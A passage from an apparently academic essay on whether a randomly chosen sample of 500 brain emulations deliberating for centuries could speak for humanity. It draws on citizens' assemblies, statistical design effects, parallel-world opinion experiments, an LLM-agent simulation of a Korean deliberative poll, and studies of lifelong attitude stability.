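This seems right about understanding a decision, but people accept many things they do not fully understand. A patient can sincerely agree with a diagnosis without knowing which of her other beliefs about the body it contradicts. The objection has more force when the conclusion is about values. If the 500 reported that human beings should give up their biological form, someone who heard only the verdict would not know whether it rested on a view about suffering, personal identity or God, and we could hardly say that person shared it.

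The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argues that deference is a matter of degree. Citizens who set up an institution, monitor it and can take away its powers have not deferred blindly, even if they don't control its individual decisions. Lafont answers that people who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they could change their minds later. That comparison is unfair to a body with one task and a fixed term, and most democracies already leave some decisions to courts and central banks. But Mansbridge's argument depends on the public being able to reverse course. The long reflection is supposed to guide steps that nobody can reverse, so the right to dismiss the 500 would be worth little once humanity had acted on their advice.

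André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg propose "semi-blind deference". A citizen may simply follow a mini-public that confirms what she already thought. If it contradicts her, or if she is undecided, she should look at its reasons and at other sources. She should also look more closely if the mini-public was nearly evenly split, for example 52 to 48. Lafont finds this sensible but says none of it is blind in her sense. In the first case the citizen follows her own opinion, and in the others she examines the arguments for herself.

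Their proposal therefore comes close to her own position, but it would be hard to apply to the emulations. A citizens' assembly can publish a report that an interested voter can read in an evening, whereas 500 people thinking for 300 years would produce 150,000 person-years of thought. Any summary short enough for the living to read would leave out nearly all of it, and they would have to trust whoever wrote it.

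Warren (2020), in *Participatory Deliberative Democracy in Complex Mass Societies*, adds that the complaint applies to few real institutions. Almost all mini-publics only advise voters or officials, and their supporters mostly want them to supplement elected bodies. He also argues that large societies could not function without shortcuts, and that few of these require blind deference. His description of existing practice is fair, and Lafont favours several advisory uses, but his reply does little to support making the verdict of the 500 binding.

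### Assemblies compared with referendums

When a citizens' assembly makes a recommendation and the whole electorate then votes on it, the difference between the two results roughly measures the gap that concerns Lafont. British Columbia and Ireland provide five such votes.

| Referendum | What the assembly recommended | Voters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | A new electoral system, backed by 146 members to 7 (95%) | 57.7% |
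| British Columbia, 2009 | The same electoral system | 39.1% |
| Ireland, abortion, 2018 | Abortion without restriction as to reason, backed by 64% of members | 66.4% |
| Ireland, family, 2024 | Constitutional protection for families not based on marriage | 32.3% |
| Ireland, care, 2024 | A duty on the state to support care in the home and the community | 26.1% |

British Columbia's assembly comes closest to the pattern Lafont describes. Its 160 members, chosen by lottery, spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems and agreed almost unanimously on a form of the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates. A majority of voters supported the change in 2005, but it fell short of the 60 percent the government required. Support was nearly 38 percentage points higher in the assembly than among voters. Four years later, a majority of voters opposed the change.

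In Ireland's abortion referendum, the assembly and the voters seem to have agreed almost exactly. Voters appear to have disagreed with another assembly, on gender equality, in 2024, when they heavily rejected changes developed from its recommendations.

These comparisons are less informative than they look, partly because the assembly and the electorate often answer different questions. In 2018, Irish voters decided whether to remove a constitutional ban on most abortions and let parliament regulate the matter. In one earlier assembly ballot, 87 percent of members voted against keeping the ban in full, and in another, 57 percent voted to replace it with an explicit power for parliament to legislate. The 64 percent came from a later ballot on what the law should allow. Depending on the ballot, the assembly was about 21 points more favourable to change than the electorate, 9 points less favourable,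 or almost identical to it.

The wording also changed before the 2024 votes. The assembly wanted to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community, but the government's amendment said only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. Some people who agreed with the assembly therefore had reason to vote no, so the result cannot show how far the public was from the assembly's view.

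Support for the assembly's recommendation in British Columbia fell by almost 19 points between the 2005 and 2009 referendums, although the assembly had disbanded and its recommendation had not changed. By 2009 the ballot question was different, voters could see a map of the proposed districts, and both campaigns had public money. If results can change that much in four years, a single referendum is a poor measure of how far an assembly's views are from the public's.

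Referendums also don't measure actual opinion in the strict sense of what people think without having deliberated. Voters have usually heard a campaign, and some have read the assembly's arguments. Others follow its recommendation on trust, as MacKenzie and Warren suggest they should, which brings the result closer to the assembly's view without those voters coming to share it. Referendums also leave out the opinions of people who don't vote, who made up more than half of Ireland's electorate in the 2024 referendums.

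The five votes still show that an assembly can reach near-unanimity on a proposal that the public later rejects, but not that this usually happens, or that deliberation is the cause when it does. In all five, voters had the final say, so those who disagreed with the assembly did not have to defer to it.

### Whether the public accepts such decisions

Surveys can show whether people are willing to accept a mini-public's decision, which is a different question from whether they ought to. Lafont insists on the difference because she thinks only arguments can settle what is legitimate. But supporters often say that citizens will trust a mini-public because its members are like them. That is a claim about what people think, so surveys can help test it.

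In a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, people who saw the members of a citizens' assembly as like them were significantly more likely to accept its overall outcome, even after the researchers allowed for whether they liked that outcome. Lafont points out that "like me" can mean several things. Some of the questions contrasted the members with politicians, so a respondent might only have meant that the members were ordinary people. When asked about a particular issue, respondents wanted enough members who resembled them on the trait that mattered for that issue. They also thought it important to include people from the opposing camp.

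Lafont takes this as a sign that citizens do not regard just any ordinary person as their representative. The findings fit her argument from disagreement well, because respondents noticed that some members would disagree with them. They are weaker evidence about changed views, because someone may say that assembly members are like her based on their jobs and backgrounds, without knowing how far their opinions have moved.

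Evidence from the United States suggests that people have limited trust even in bodies that only give advice. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil (2021) studied the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel of randomly chosen voters examines a ballot measure and writes a short statement for the rest of the electorate. They ran survey experiments in three states to see whether the panels influenced what voters knew and how they voted, and whether any influence depended on voters seeing the panels as legitimate. On average, respondents were either unsure about the panels or inclined to distrust them. People of colour trusted the panels more than white respondents did, and the poor trusted them more than the rich. A lottery seems to appeal most to groups that have often had less influence over elected politicians.

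People are even less willing to hand over the decision itself. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger ran the same conjoint experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Respondents judged hypothetical mini-publics whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Respondents found mini-publics moderately attractive, but in all three countries they were very reluctant to give them power and autonomy. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large number of participants or a large majority behind any recommendation.

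The demand for large majorities makes sense given Lafont's argument from disagreement. A citizen who took no part has much better grounds for thinking she would have agreed if 90 percent of a representative sample agree than if 52 percent do. But a large majority does not answer the argument from changed views. If 450 of the 500 emulations came to hold a position that hardly any living person holds, the size of the majority might reassure some people, but the strangeness of the conclusion would alarm others.

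Ballangé (2024), in *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?*, argues that supporters of mini-publics have underestimated what it takes to earn public trust and risk a backlash. She holds that trust should be contingent and should not rest solely on the benefits they are thought to bring to democracy. A city that holds an assembly every year can build a record that residents can judge, but a reflection meant to settle humanity's values once would have no earlier results to check.

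## What a changed sample can still tell us about everyone else

Lafont accepts that a well-run Deliberative Poll reflects what most citizens would think on reflection, and disputes only whether that gives the participants a right to decide. She may be conceding too much. A sample whose opinions have changed can be good evidence of what other people would have come to think, but this inference depends on assumptions, and participants usually violate one of them by arguing with one another.

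### Two opinions for every person

Medical statisticians imagine two outcomes for each patient in a drug trial, one with the drug and one without it. We can do the same for deliberation. Let Y(0) be the opinion a person holds without deliberating, and Y(1) the opinion that person would hold after deliberating in a specified way. On a yes-or-no question, a yes scores 1 and a no scores 0, so the average score in a population is the share who say yes.

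An ordinary poll estimates actual opinion, which is the population average of Y(0). The last questionnaire of a Deliberative Poll estimates counterfactual opinion, which is the population average of Y(1). When support for keeping humanity's biological form falls from 70 to 20 percent among the 500 emulations, 70 percent is the estimate of actual opinion and 20 percent is the estimate of counterfactual opinion.

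In this notation, Lafont's objection that changed participants no longer mirror the public means that the average of Y(1) differs from the average of Y(0). That is true whenever deliberation changes the overall result, but it is no reason to doubt the sample as an estimate of Y(1). *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin and co-authors, makes a similar reply. The lottery drew the sample from the whole public, including people who stayed at home, so the estimate of what the public would think after deliberating includes them.

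Normally nobody can observe a person's opinion both with and without deliberation at the same time, because the same person can't both have deliberated and not have deliberated. A control group solves this problem for averages but not for individuals. Emulation comes closer to solving it for individuals too, since the original provides the opinion without deliberation, Y(0), and the copy provides the opinion after deliberation, Y(1), but only for the 500 people the lottery picked.

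### What the inference assumes

The sample has to be random, as the 500 are by stipulation. Everyone also has to go through the same process, because Y(1) has no definite meaning until someone specifies the deliberation. Different briefing papers would define a different Y(1), and so would 200 years of reflection instead of 300. Fishkin and his co-authors accept that claims about "good conditions" need continual questioning.

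The inference also assumes that a person's Y(1) does not depend on who else takes part. Most drug trials meet this condition, since one patient's pills do not lower another patient's blood pressure. Vaccine trials may not, because vaccinated people can protect unvaccinated neighbours. Deliberation fails the condition because participants are meant to influence one another. Goyal and colleagues found that opinions shifted further in favour of a proposal in groups whose members had spoken more favourably about it.

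Suppose one of the emulations, Maria, would change her mind about extending human life if a retired hospice nurse in her community described hospice work, but would otherwise keep her old view. Maria's Y(1) then depends on who her companions are. For the same reason, if the lottery missed a rare view, its absence could change what everyone else comes to think.

Much of the inference still holds if counterfactual opinion is redefined as the average final opinion people would reach if a lottery sorted all of humanity into communities of 500 that deliberated separately. One randomly chosen community would give an unbiased estimate of that average, meaning that the errors would average out to zero over many repetitions. But any single estimate could be far off, because everyone in that community would have shared the same companions and history.

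Other definitions are also reasonable. If everyone deliberated, people would also argue across communities. Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which a whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. Unlike the members of a sample, participants would go home to families and neighbours who had also deliberated. Eight billion people arguing for 300 years would also form movements and institutions that a community of 500 could not. The 500 would have to state in their report which of these hypothetical publics they claim to describe.

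### How many people a community counts as

Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview people village by village. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so 20 people from one village provide less information about a country than 20 people from 20 villages. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of people in each group, and ρ (rho) is the share of the total variation in opinion that is common to a group. If ρ is 0, people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups. If it is 1, everyone in a group has the same opinion. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent people who would provide an equally precise estimate.

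The formula follows from splitting each final opinion into the population average, a shift that everyone in the group shares, and a personal deviation. If σ² is the total variance of opinion, the shared shifts have variance ρσ² and the personal deviations have variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over the group's *m* members divides the personal part by *m*, but leaves the shared part as large as it was. The variance of the group's average is therefore

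ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*m* = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The average of *m* independent people would have variance σ²/*m*, so the term in square brackets measures how much deliberating together increases the variance. The table applies it to the 500, with margins of error for an evenly divided question.

| Arrangement | ρ | Design effect | 500 people count as | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence on one another | 0 | 1 | 500 | 4.4 points |
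| Groups of 13 | 0.05 | 1.6 | about 312 | 5.5 points |
| One community of 500 | 0.05 | 25.95 | about 19 | 22 points |
| One community of 500 | 0.5 | 250.5 | about 2 | Too wide to be useful |

A weekend poll that splits its participants into many small groups therefore loses little precision when ρ is 0.05, but a single community loses nearly all of it. Recruiting more members would hardly help, because the effective number of people approaches 1/ρ as *m* grows. At a ρ of 0.05, even a community of a million would count as only 20 people.

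Nineteen people can still be enough for a rough conclusion. Suppose deliberation had no overall effect, so communities would end at 70 percent support on average. With a ρ of 0.05, a single community would typically land about 10 points from that average, and a result of 20 percent would be almost impossible. Seeing that result would therefore be strong evidence that deliberation reduces support, although the true counterfactual figure might be 10 percent or 35 percent. With a ρ of 0.5, communities would typically land about 32 points from the average, and a result of 20 percent would not be especially surprising.

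The example uses the same ρ for small and large groups, which may be wrong. Small groups differ from one another partly because of who happens to be in them. If 55 percent of the public favour a proposal, about 36 percent of randomly chosen groups of 13 will begin with a majority against it, compared with about 1 percent of randomly chosen communities of 500. But later accidents, such as who becomes a community's most admired teacher, can affect all 500 members at once. Nobody knows whether the chance differences in initial membership or the later accidents would matter more.

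### Why one run cannot reveal its own ρ

If there is only one community, its shared shift changes the average, but nothing in its 500 questionnaires reveals the shift. A final result of 20 percent could mean that such communities would average 20 percent and this one was typical, or that they would average 55 percent and this one drifted 35 points below.

The usual margin of error can make this worse, because it depends on how much people in the sample disagree. Mutual influence tends to reduce disagreement, so it shrinks the reported margin even as it makes the result less reliable. If all 500 people agreed, the reported margin would be zero, whether every possible community would have reached the same conclusion or one persuasive member had won over the rest in the second century of deliberation.

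Estimating ρ takes at least two communities, and two or three give only a rough figure. Running many communities would improve the estimate but would take much more computing. Such repetitions are uncommon in history, so the evidence on whether parallel groups agree comes mainly from small studies and artificial settings.

### Three Scottish juries

In 2013 and 2014, researchers held citizens' juries in three Scottish towns to discuss which principles should guide decisions about wind farms. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) compares the three juries. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart, with the same facilitators and timetable. Coldstream had no wind farm nearby, Helensburgh had one under consideration, and Aberfeldy had a large one within ten kilometres.

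The 47 jurors answered the same questions four times. The table gives each jury's average score at the start and the end. Positive scores are more favourable to wind power. The last column gives the ρ implied by the published averages and standard deviations.

| Scale | Coldstream | Helensburgh | Aberfeldy | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power and energy policy (−12 to 12) | 2.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 to −8.2 | 4.3 to 2.3 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
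| Wind farms in the locality (−14 to 14) | 0.1 to −0.7 | −1.3 to −5.9 | 1.4 to −1.4 | 0 to 0.21 |
| Wind farm planning (−14 to 14) | 4.4 to 2.9 | 1.4 to −5.7 | 5.3 to 4.4 | 0.04 to 0.45 |

At the start, jurors' opinions had little to do with which jury they sat on. By the end, their jury accounted for about half of the variation in opinion on energy policy (ρ = 0.50) and nearly as much on planning. With a ρ of 0.50, the 47 jurors together provide only about as much information as six independent people. From the Helensburgh jury alone, an observer would have concluded that informed Scots turn strongly against wind power, and from the Aberfeldy jury alone that they remain mildly in favour.

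However, the juries were not a clean test of whether the same deliberation can end differently. The towns differed in their experience of wind farms, and many people in Helensburgh work at a nearby nuclear submarine base. Residents there might have reacted badly to the evidence whoever else was in the room, and the calculation of ρ cannot separate the effect of the town from the effect of the jury. Two of the five witnesses were also different in Coldstream.

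Helensburgh's jury was also lopsided, with ten men and four women. Most of the recruits who failed to turn up had expressed moderate support for wind energy, and a juror who favoured wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". Thompson and colleagues think this imbalance of views probably explains the result. If so, the result is an example of companions changing a person's Y(1), though the imbalance began with a recruitment failure.

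Most of the change came early. The Helensburgh jury lost 8.6 points on energy policy overall. It lost 7 on the first day, when jurors heard and questioned the witnesses, recovered slightly before the second day, and then lost only about 2 during the formal deliberation. This suggests that a group can set its direction quickly. It does not show that information alone moved the jurors, because they also talked among themselves on the first day while working in groups to choose questions for the witnesses.

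A better comparison would use parallel juries that start with the same mix of opinions. *Commercial use of health data* describes two 18-person juries, in Manchester and York, whose organisers matched them this way. Each had seven people who were very willing to share their medical records for research, six who were fairly willing, four who were unwilling and one who did not know. Matching means that a difference in initial willingness cannot explain any difference in the verdicts, although a single pair provides only one comparison.

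Another British pair seems to have agreed on at least one question. In *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, two 17-person juries considered the use of health records over three days. By the end, 33 of the 34 jurors supported using the records for research, so both juries must have been nearly unanimous. On consent, 24 jurors wanted patients to be able to opt out, 6 wanted an opt-in system and 3 wanted no consent process. It is unclear whether the two juries agreed about consent, because the 24 who favored an opt-out could have been split evenly between them or 17 to 7.

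### Luck in the membership and luck in the conversation

Two groups may reach different conclusions because they have different members or because their conversations happened to go differently. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) isolated the second cause by reconvening the same online juries on similar cases, under new pseudonyms so that members did not realise they had deliberated together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected chance events early in a discussion to lead the same jury to different verdicts.

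That is encouraging, but some of the consistency arose because discussion strengthened each jury's initial majority. This makes one jury more predictable but increases the differences between juries. If seven of twelve members start in favour in one jury and only five in another, a small chance difference in selection can become a large difference in the final vote. The same tendency would do less damage on most questions in a community of 500, because its initial majority will usually match the public's, but it could still matter on questions that divide the public almost evenly.

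Deliberation can make some judgments less predictable. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. Individual jurors' views on suitable punitive damages were already erratic, and deliberation made the dollar awards more so. When jurors rated how severe a punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. The form of the question therefore seems to affect how well parallel groups agree. The 500 deliberators might agree more closely with a parallel community on whether animal suffering matters than on what share of humanity's resources to spend preventing it.

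The mock juries' dollar awards were also systematically higher than the amount their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Comparing juries with one another would not expose this bias, because it affects all of them. An accurate estimate of what the public would think after deliberating would also include the bias. Such an estimate may therefore be poor advice, because it can reflect bad arguments that people find persuasive.

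### Parallel worlds of music and politics

Online experiments can repeat a social process more often than organisers of citizens' juries can. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The experimenters randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

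All eight worlds began with the same songs, no downloads and statistically indistinguishable visitors, but different songs became hits in each. Popularity was also more unequal than among people who chose independently. Both effects grew when the experimenters listed songs in order of popularity, which made earlier choices more noticeable. Quality, measured by a song's popularity among the independent listeners, still had some influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible.

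*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) applied the same method to political opinions. In the first experiment, 2,271 Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of ten worlds, participants could see which party's earlier respondents were more likely to agree. In the other two they could not, and the parties did not differ significantly on any statement.

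Once people could see which party was more favourable, large partisan divisions appeared, but their direction varied between worlds. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. If Democrats were the more favourable party on a statement in one world, the chances that they would be in another were roughly even. The pattern among the first ten people to respond predicted later responses much better than the opinions of people who had answered independently.

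A survey in one of these worlds would have been accurate about that world but could have been badly wrong about another. Macy and colleagues conclude that opinion surveys in general may predict another sample from the same population well but fail for a second population that started out identical, which is the risk of relying on a single community.

Participants in neither experiment deliberated or exchanged reasons. Good arguments might lead parallel communities to the same conclusion in a way that download counts cannot. But conversation can also add social pressure, and Macy and colleagues expected that influence would have been stronger if their participants had been able to talk. In a second version of their experiment, participants had to choose an explanation for each partisan pattern and predict which party would agree, with a chance of winning 100 dollars. Social influence was weaker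 and the outcomes were more predictable, which suggests that attention to content reduces social influence.

Arnout van de Rijt later reanalysed the music data and found that the eight worlds were converging on the choices of people who had seen no download counts. Macy and colleagues suggest this happened because every download of an unpopular song raised its visible count, which made the next visitor a little more likely to try it. In their own experiment, participants saw only which party was ahead, so support for the other position could grow unnoticed until it took the lead. Macy and colleagues found no convergence in that experiment, although they could not rule it out over a longer run. A community that keeps a record of minority arguments may recover more easily from an unlucky start than one that teaches newcomers only the prevailing view.

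Macy and colleagues chose unfamiliar issues so that participants would have few settled opinions. Some questions in a long reflection are also unfamiliar. Few people have considered how to divide the resources of distant star systems or whether to create minds unlike any that now exist. ρ is likely to be higher on these questions than on whether torture is wrong, where most people have firm views and parallel communities would probably agree. A single community's answer to an unfamiliar question would therefore probably be weaker evidence of what everyone else would have concluded.

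### A simulated panel and a real one

Even several communities would give a misleading answer if their members did not change as the people they represent would. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this by comparing AI agents with a real deliberating panel. The panel came from South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberative session.

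The researchers built 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey, choosing records that matched the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent was a language model with a profile listing a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. The researchers repeated the exercise with six different models.

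The table gives the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side. In the last column, the same agents went through three rounds without seeing anyone else's contributions.

| Panel | Start | After information | After debate | After rounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | Not applicable |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
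| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The real panel favoured resuming construction throughout, while all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. A simulated panel could match the real one at one stage and not at the next. Claude-Haiku-5.5 began closest to the real panel, within sampling error, but finished 22 points away. Qwen-3.8-flash began 32 points too high, came within about 2 points after the information stage, and then moved away again.

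In the real panel, the balance between the two sides stayed almost the same while about a third of the members made up their minds. The undecided share fell from 35.8 percent to 3.3 percent. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming construction therefore rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting it rose from about 28 to 40 percent. A simulation that got only the balance right would have missed most of this change.

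The other participants also had surprisingly little effect on the results of the simulated debates. Agents that spent the three rounds alone ended within 9 points of those that debated. Jang and colleagues then gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only its supposed source. When the argument was attributed to the agent's own previous turn, 81 to 93 percent switched sides. When it was attributed to another participant, between 10 and 57 percent did, depending on the model. In every model, fewer agents switched when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no source.

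In a separate test on Korean environmental and family policies, the researchers started groups of six with everyone on one side, everyone on the other, or an even split. On six of seven questions, these groups ended close together. That isn't enough to conclude that ρ was low and the result trustworthy, because all the agents ran on the same model, and any bias in it would push every group the same way. Agreement among parallel groups shows that an answer is repeatable, but it cannot show that real people would have reached it.

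When asked directly, all six models correctly identified the panel's recommendation to resume construction, so a lack of information about the real outcome does not explain the mismatch. Giving the reactors a fictional name made the simulations no more accurate. The final results improved when the researchers gave each agent its respondent's real starting answer, mostly because agents took the side they were given. The real process also included expert presentations, questions and moderators and lasted much longer, so the simulation's shorter process may explain some of the mismatch.

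These agents are thin profiles, not brain emulations. Five facts about a retired teacher in Busan leave out nearly everything that would determine how she responds to an argument about nuclear waste, and the language model fills the gap with its own tendencies. So the agents' failure is no evidence that accurate brain emulations would fail in the same way. It does show that researchers must test how a stand-in's views change, as well as what they are at the start.

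The case of the 500 stipulates only that every emulation would answer as its original does on the first morning. A fault in the copying process might leave all of a person's existing opinions intact but make the emulation slightly too ready to agree with others. No survey on the first morning would detect it, and parallel communities would all share it. Technicians could look for such a fault by putting emulations and originals through the same weekend of deliberation, in many small groups, and comparing how far opinions moved in each set. They would still miss a defect that takes decades to affect anyone's opinions.

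## What centuries add to the change seen over a weekend

A weekend test would miss any fault or ordinary human change that takes decades to appear. Deliberative Polls measure how a few days of argument change people who then go home, and going home affects whether the changes last. In Dallas, Fishkin and colleagues found that most of the overall change in policy views had faded ten months after the participants returned to their usual company.

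Unlike participants in a weekend event, the 500 emulations can't go home, and for 300 years each one's only friends, teachers and opponents are the other 499. People who change their surroundings for years are a closer comparison. The best-known study of such people began at Bennington College, then a small women's college in Vermont.

### The Bennington women

In 1935 the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb was teaching at Bennington College, where most students came from rich, conservative families and most teachers supported Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Newcomb surveyed the students when they arrived and during their time at the college, and found that they grew more liberal the longer they stayed. In a mock election in 1936, 62 percent of first-year students backed the Republican, Alf Landon, but only 15 percent of third- and fourth-year students did.

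The difference lasted. Newcomb traced many of the women around 1960, and in the 1980s he, Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen set out to find them again. According to their grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, they planned to telephone about 400 of the women and link their answers to those from the 1930s and 1960s. In the 1984 election, when the women were in their late sixties, they preferred Walter Mondale to Ronald Reagan by about three to one, while other college-educated women of their age preferred Reagan by a similar margin.

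Newcomb thought that students had gained status among their classmates by adopting liberal views. Many later married men and made friends who shared those views, so it is hard to say whether the students would have kept them without that support. The distinction hardly matters for the emulations, because they stay with the same group throughout.

The Bennington study did not assign women to the college at random, and parents who chose a progressive college may have had unusually open-minded daughters. The Depression was also pushing other young Americans towards Roosevelt.

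The students' age may have mattered too. Krosnick and Alwin's *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* used American election surveys from 1956 to 1980 to compare two hypotheses. The first was that people become steadily more resistant to changing their attitudes throughout life, and the second was that they are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood and much less so afterward. The surveys supported the second. Most of the 500 would be past that age at the start, which is a reason to expect less change than at Bennington.

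The stability of adults' attitudes between election surveys is not a strong reason to expect the same stability over centuries. Most adults in these surveys have the same job, marriage and town as they had at the last one, and their attitudes may have stayed the same because their circumstances did. Nobody has moved a random sample of fifty-year-olds into a new society and followed them for decades.

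### How much people change in a lifetime

Researchers usually measure stability by the correlation between people's earlier and later scores. A correlation of 1 means the earlier score predicts the later one exactly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict it.

In 2019 the psychologist Rodica Damian and her colleagues published a comparison of personality tests that 1,795 Americans had taken in high school and again 50 years later. The average correlation across traits was 0.23, or 0.31 after they allowed for measurement error. A Scottish team led by Mathew Harris asked 174 people aged 77 to rate themselves on six traits that their teachers had rated 63 years earlier, and a straightforward comparison found no significant correlation on any trait. Part of the mismatch may come from the change of rater, since a teacher and a former pupil could describe the pupil differently even if the pupil hadn't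 changed.

Political leanings seem to last better. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time* reports on an American panel that began with high-school seniors in 1965. Of the 935 people still in the panel in 1997, three-quarters had remained politically stable. Henry and Sears (2009) report that party loyalty is among the most stable attitudes measured in long-running surveys, though it isn't completely fixed. The psychiatrist George Vaillant, who directed a study of Harvard men from college into old age, writes that "politics are set in plaster" (quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Volvocracy Votes*).

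The results for Vaillant's men and Newcomb's women are more consistent than they first appear. The women changed their views at college and then kept the new ones, while the men seem to have kept the views they already had at that age. But "three-quarters stable" is not a correlation, and it depends on how large a shift counts as a change, so these results are only roughly comparable with the personality studies. Studies of basic values, which the 500 are supposed to work out, have followed people for shorter periods than any of these.

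Historical records cover longer periods but do not track the same individuals throughout. Moral opinion in most countries has changed enormously since 1700, partly because people with the old opinions died and younger people replaced them. The Bennington researchers distinguished the stability of individuals' views from change in the whole population's views. A later grant summary on Grantome lists these as separate aims, with differences between generations as one possible explanation for the population's change.

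The 500 would deliberate for centuries with the same members throughout. This removes one familiar source of change because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, information gets corrupted as it passes from generation to generation. We would expect the 500 to change rather little if we extrapolated from the lives of individual adults, and a great deal if we extrapolated from history, but neither includes a group whose members stayed the same for centuries.

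### Two models that agree for fifty years

A worked example shows how little even a perfect fifty-year study would settle. Let *r*(*t*) be the correlation between people's starting views and their views *t* years later. In the first model, each year removes 2 percent of whatever correlation is left:

*r*(*t*) = 0.98^*t*

In the second, part of the correlation never wears away. It might come from temperament, or from convictions that people formed early and never gave up. The rest fades faster than in the first model, by 5 percent a year:

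*r*(*t*) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95^*t*

| Years | Pure decay | Permanent share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 0.30 |

The numbers are illustrations, not estimates, though both models come fairly close to Damian's 0.31 at fifty years. If views follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 means that two people picked at random have about a 62 percent chance of keeping their order. After 300 years, the chance is 60 percent in the second model and 50 percent in the first, the same as if the answers had been shuffled.

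Surveys at ten and twenty-five years would distinguish these two models, but other pairs are too similar for that. Suppose the permanent share is only 0.1 and the other 0.9 fades by 2.4 percent a year. Over the first fifty years, this model's correlation stays within 0.02 of the correlation under pure decay. That difference is about the size of the sampling error in a study of 1,800 people, so observations from a single lifetime cannot rule out either model. After 300 years, however, this model's correlation is 0.10, about 43 times as high as under pure decay.

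Both models also assume that the yearly rate of loss stays the same whatever happens to people. The Bennington study suggests that a change of surroundings can alter views a lot in a few years and very little afterwards, which neither formula describes.

### Changes in the average and changes of place

These correlations concern individuals. They do not tell us whether the group as a whole still thinks what the public thinks. Suppose four emulations rate, from 0 to 10, how much weight people should give to the interests of other animals. They begin at 2, 4, 6 and 8, with an average of 5. Here are four ways they might end, with the scores in the same order:

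| What happens | Final scores | Average | Gap from lowest to highest | Correlation with start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All become keener | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| They change places | 6, 2, 8, 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| They move closer together | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| They agree | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 0 | Undefined |

Whether a sample is statistically representative is separate from whether each emulation's view can be predicted from its original's. If every emulation becomes keener by the same amount, the group no longer matches the public, but anyone who knows the originals can still say which emulation will be the most sceptical. If the emulations instead swap positions with one another, the group matches the public perfectly, but we can't infer any original's view from its emulation's.

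In real lives, a group's average tends to shift while its members also change rank relative to one another. About 20 percent of the 1965 panel became more conservative and 5 percent moved left, which shifted the average to the right even though most members stayed where they were. Damian and her colleagues found that the typical trait had shifted by half a standard deviation over fifty years, mostly toward greater maturity, and that people's rankings had also changed a great deal.

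### Where a long deliberation might end

Over 300 years these movements could add up to at least three quite different patterns.

The emulations might all converge on the same view wherever they began. Then it would not have mattered whom the lottery picked, since 500 monks would have reached the same view as 500 Norwegians. The 500 might no longer resemble anyone alive, but their answer would be strong evidence of what everyone else would have concluded under the same conditions.

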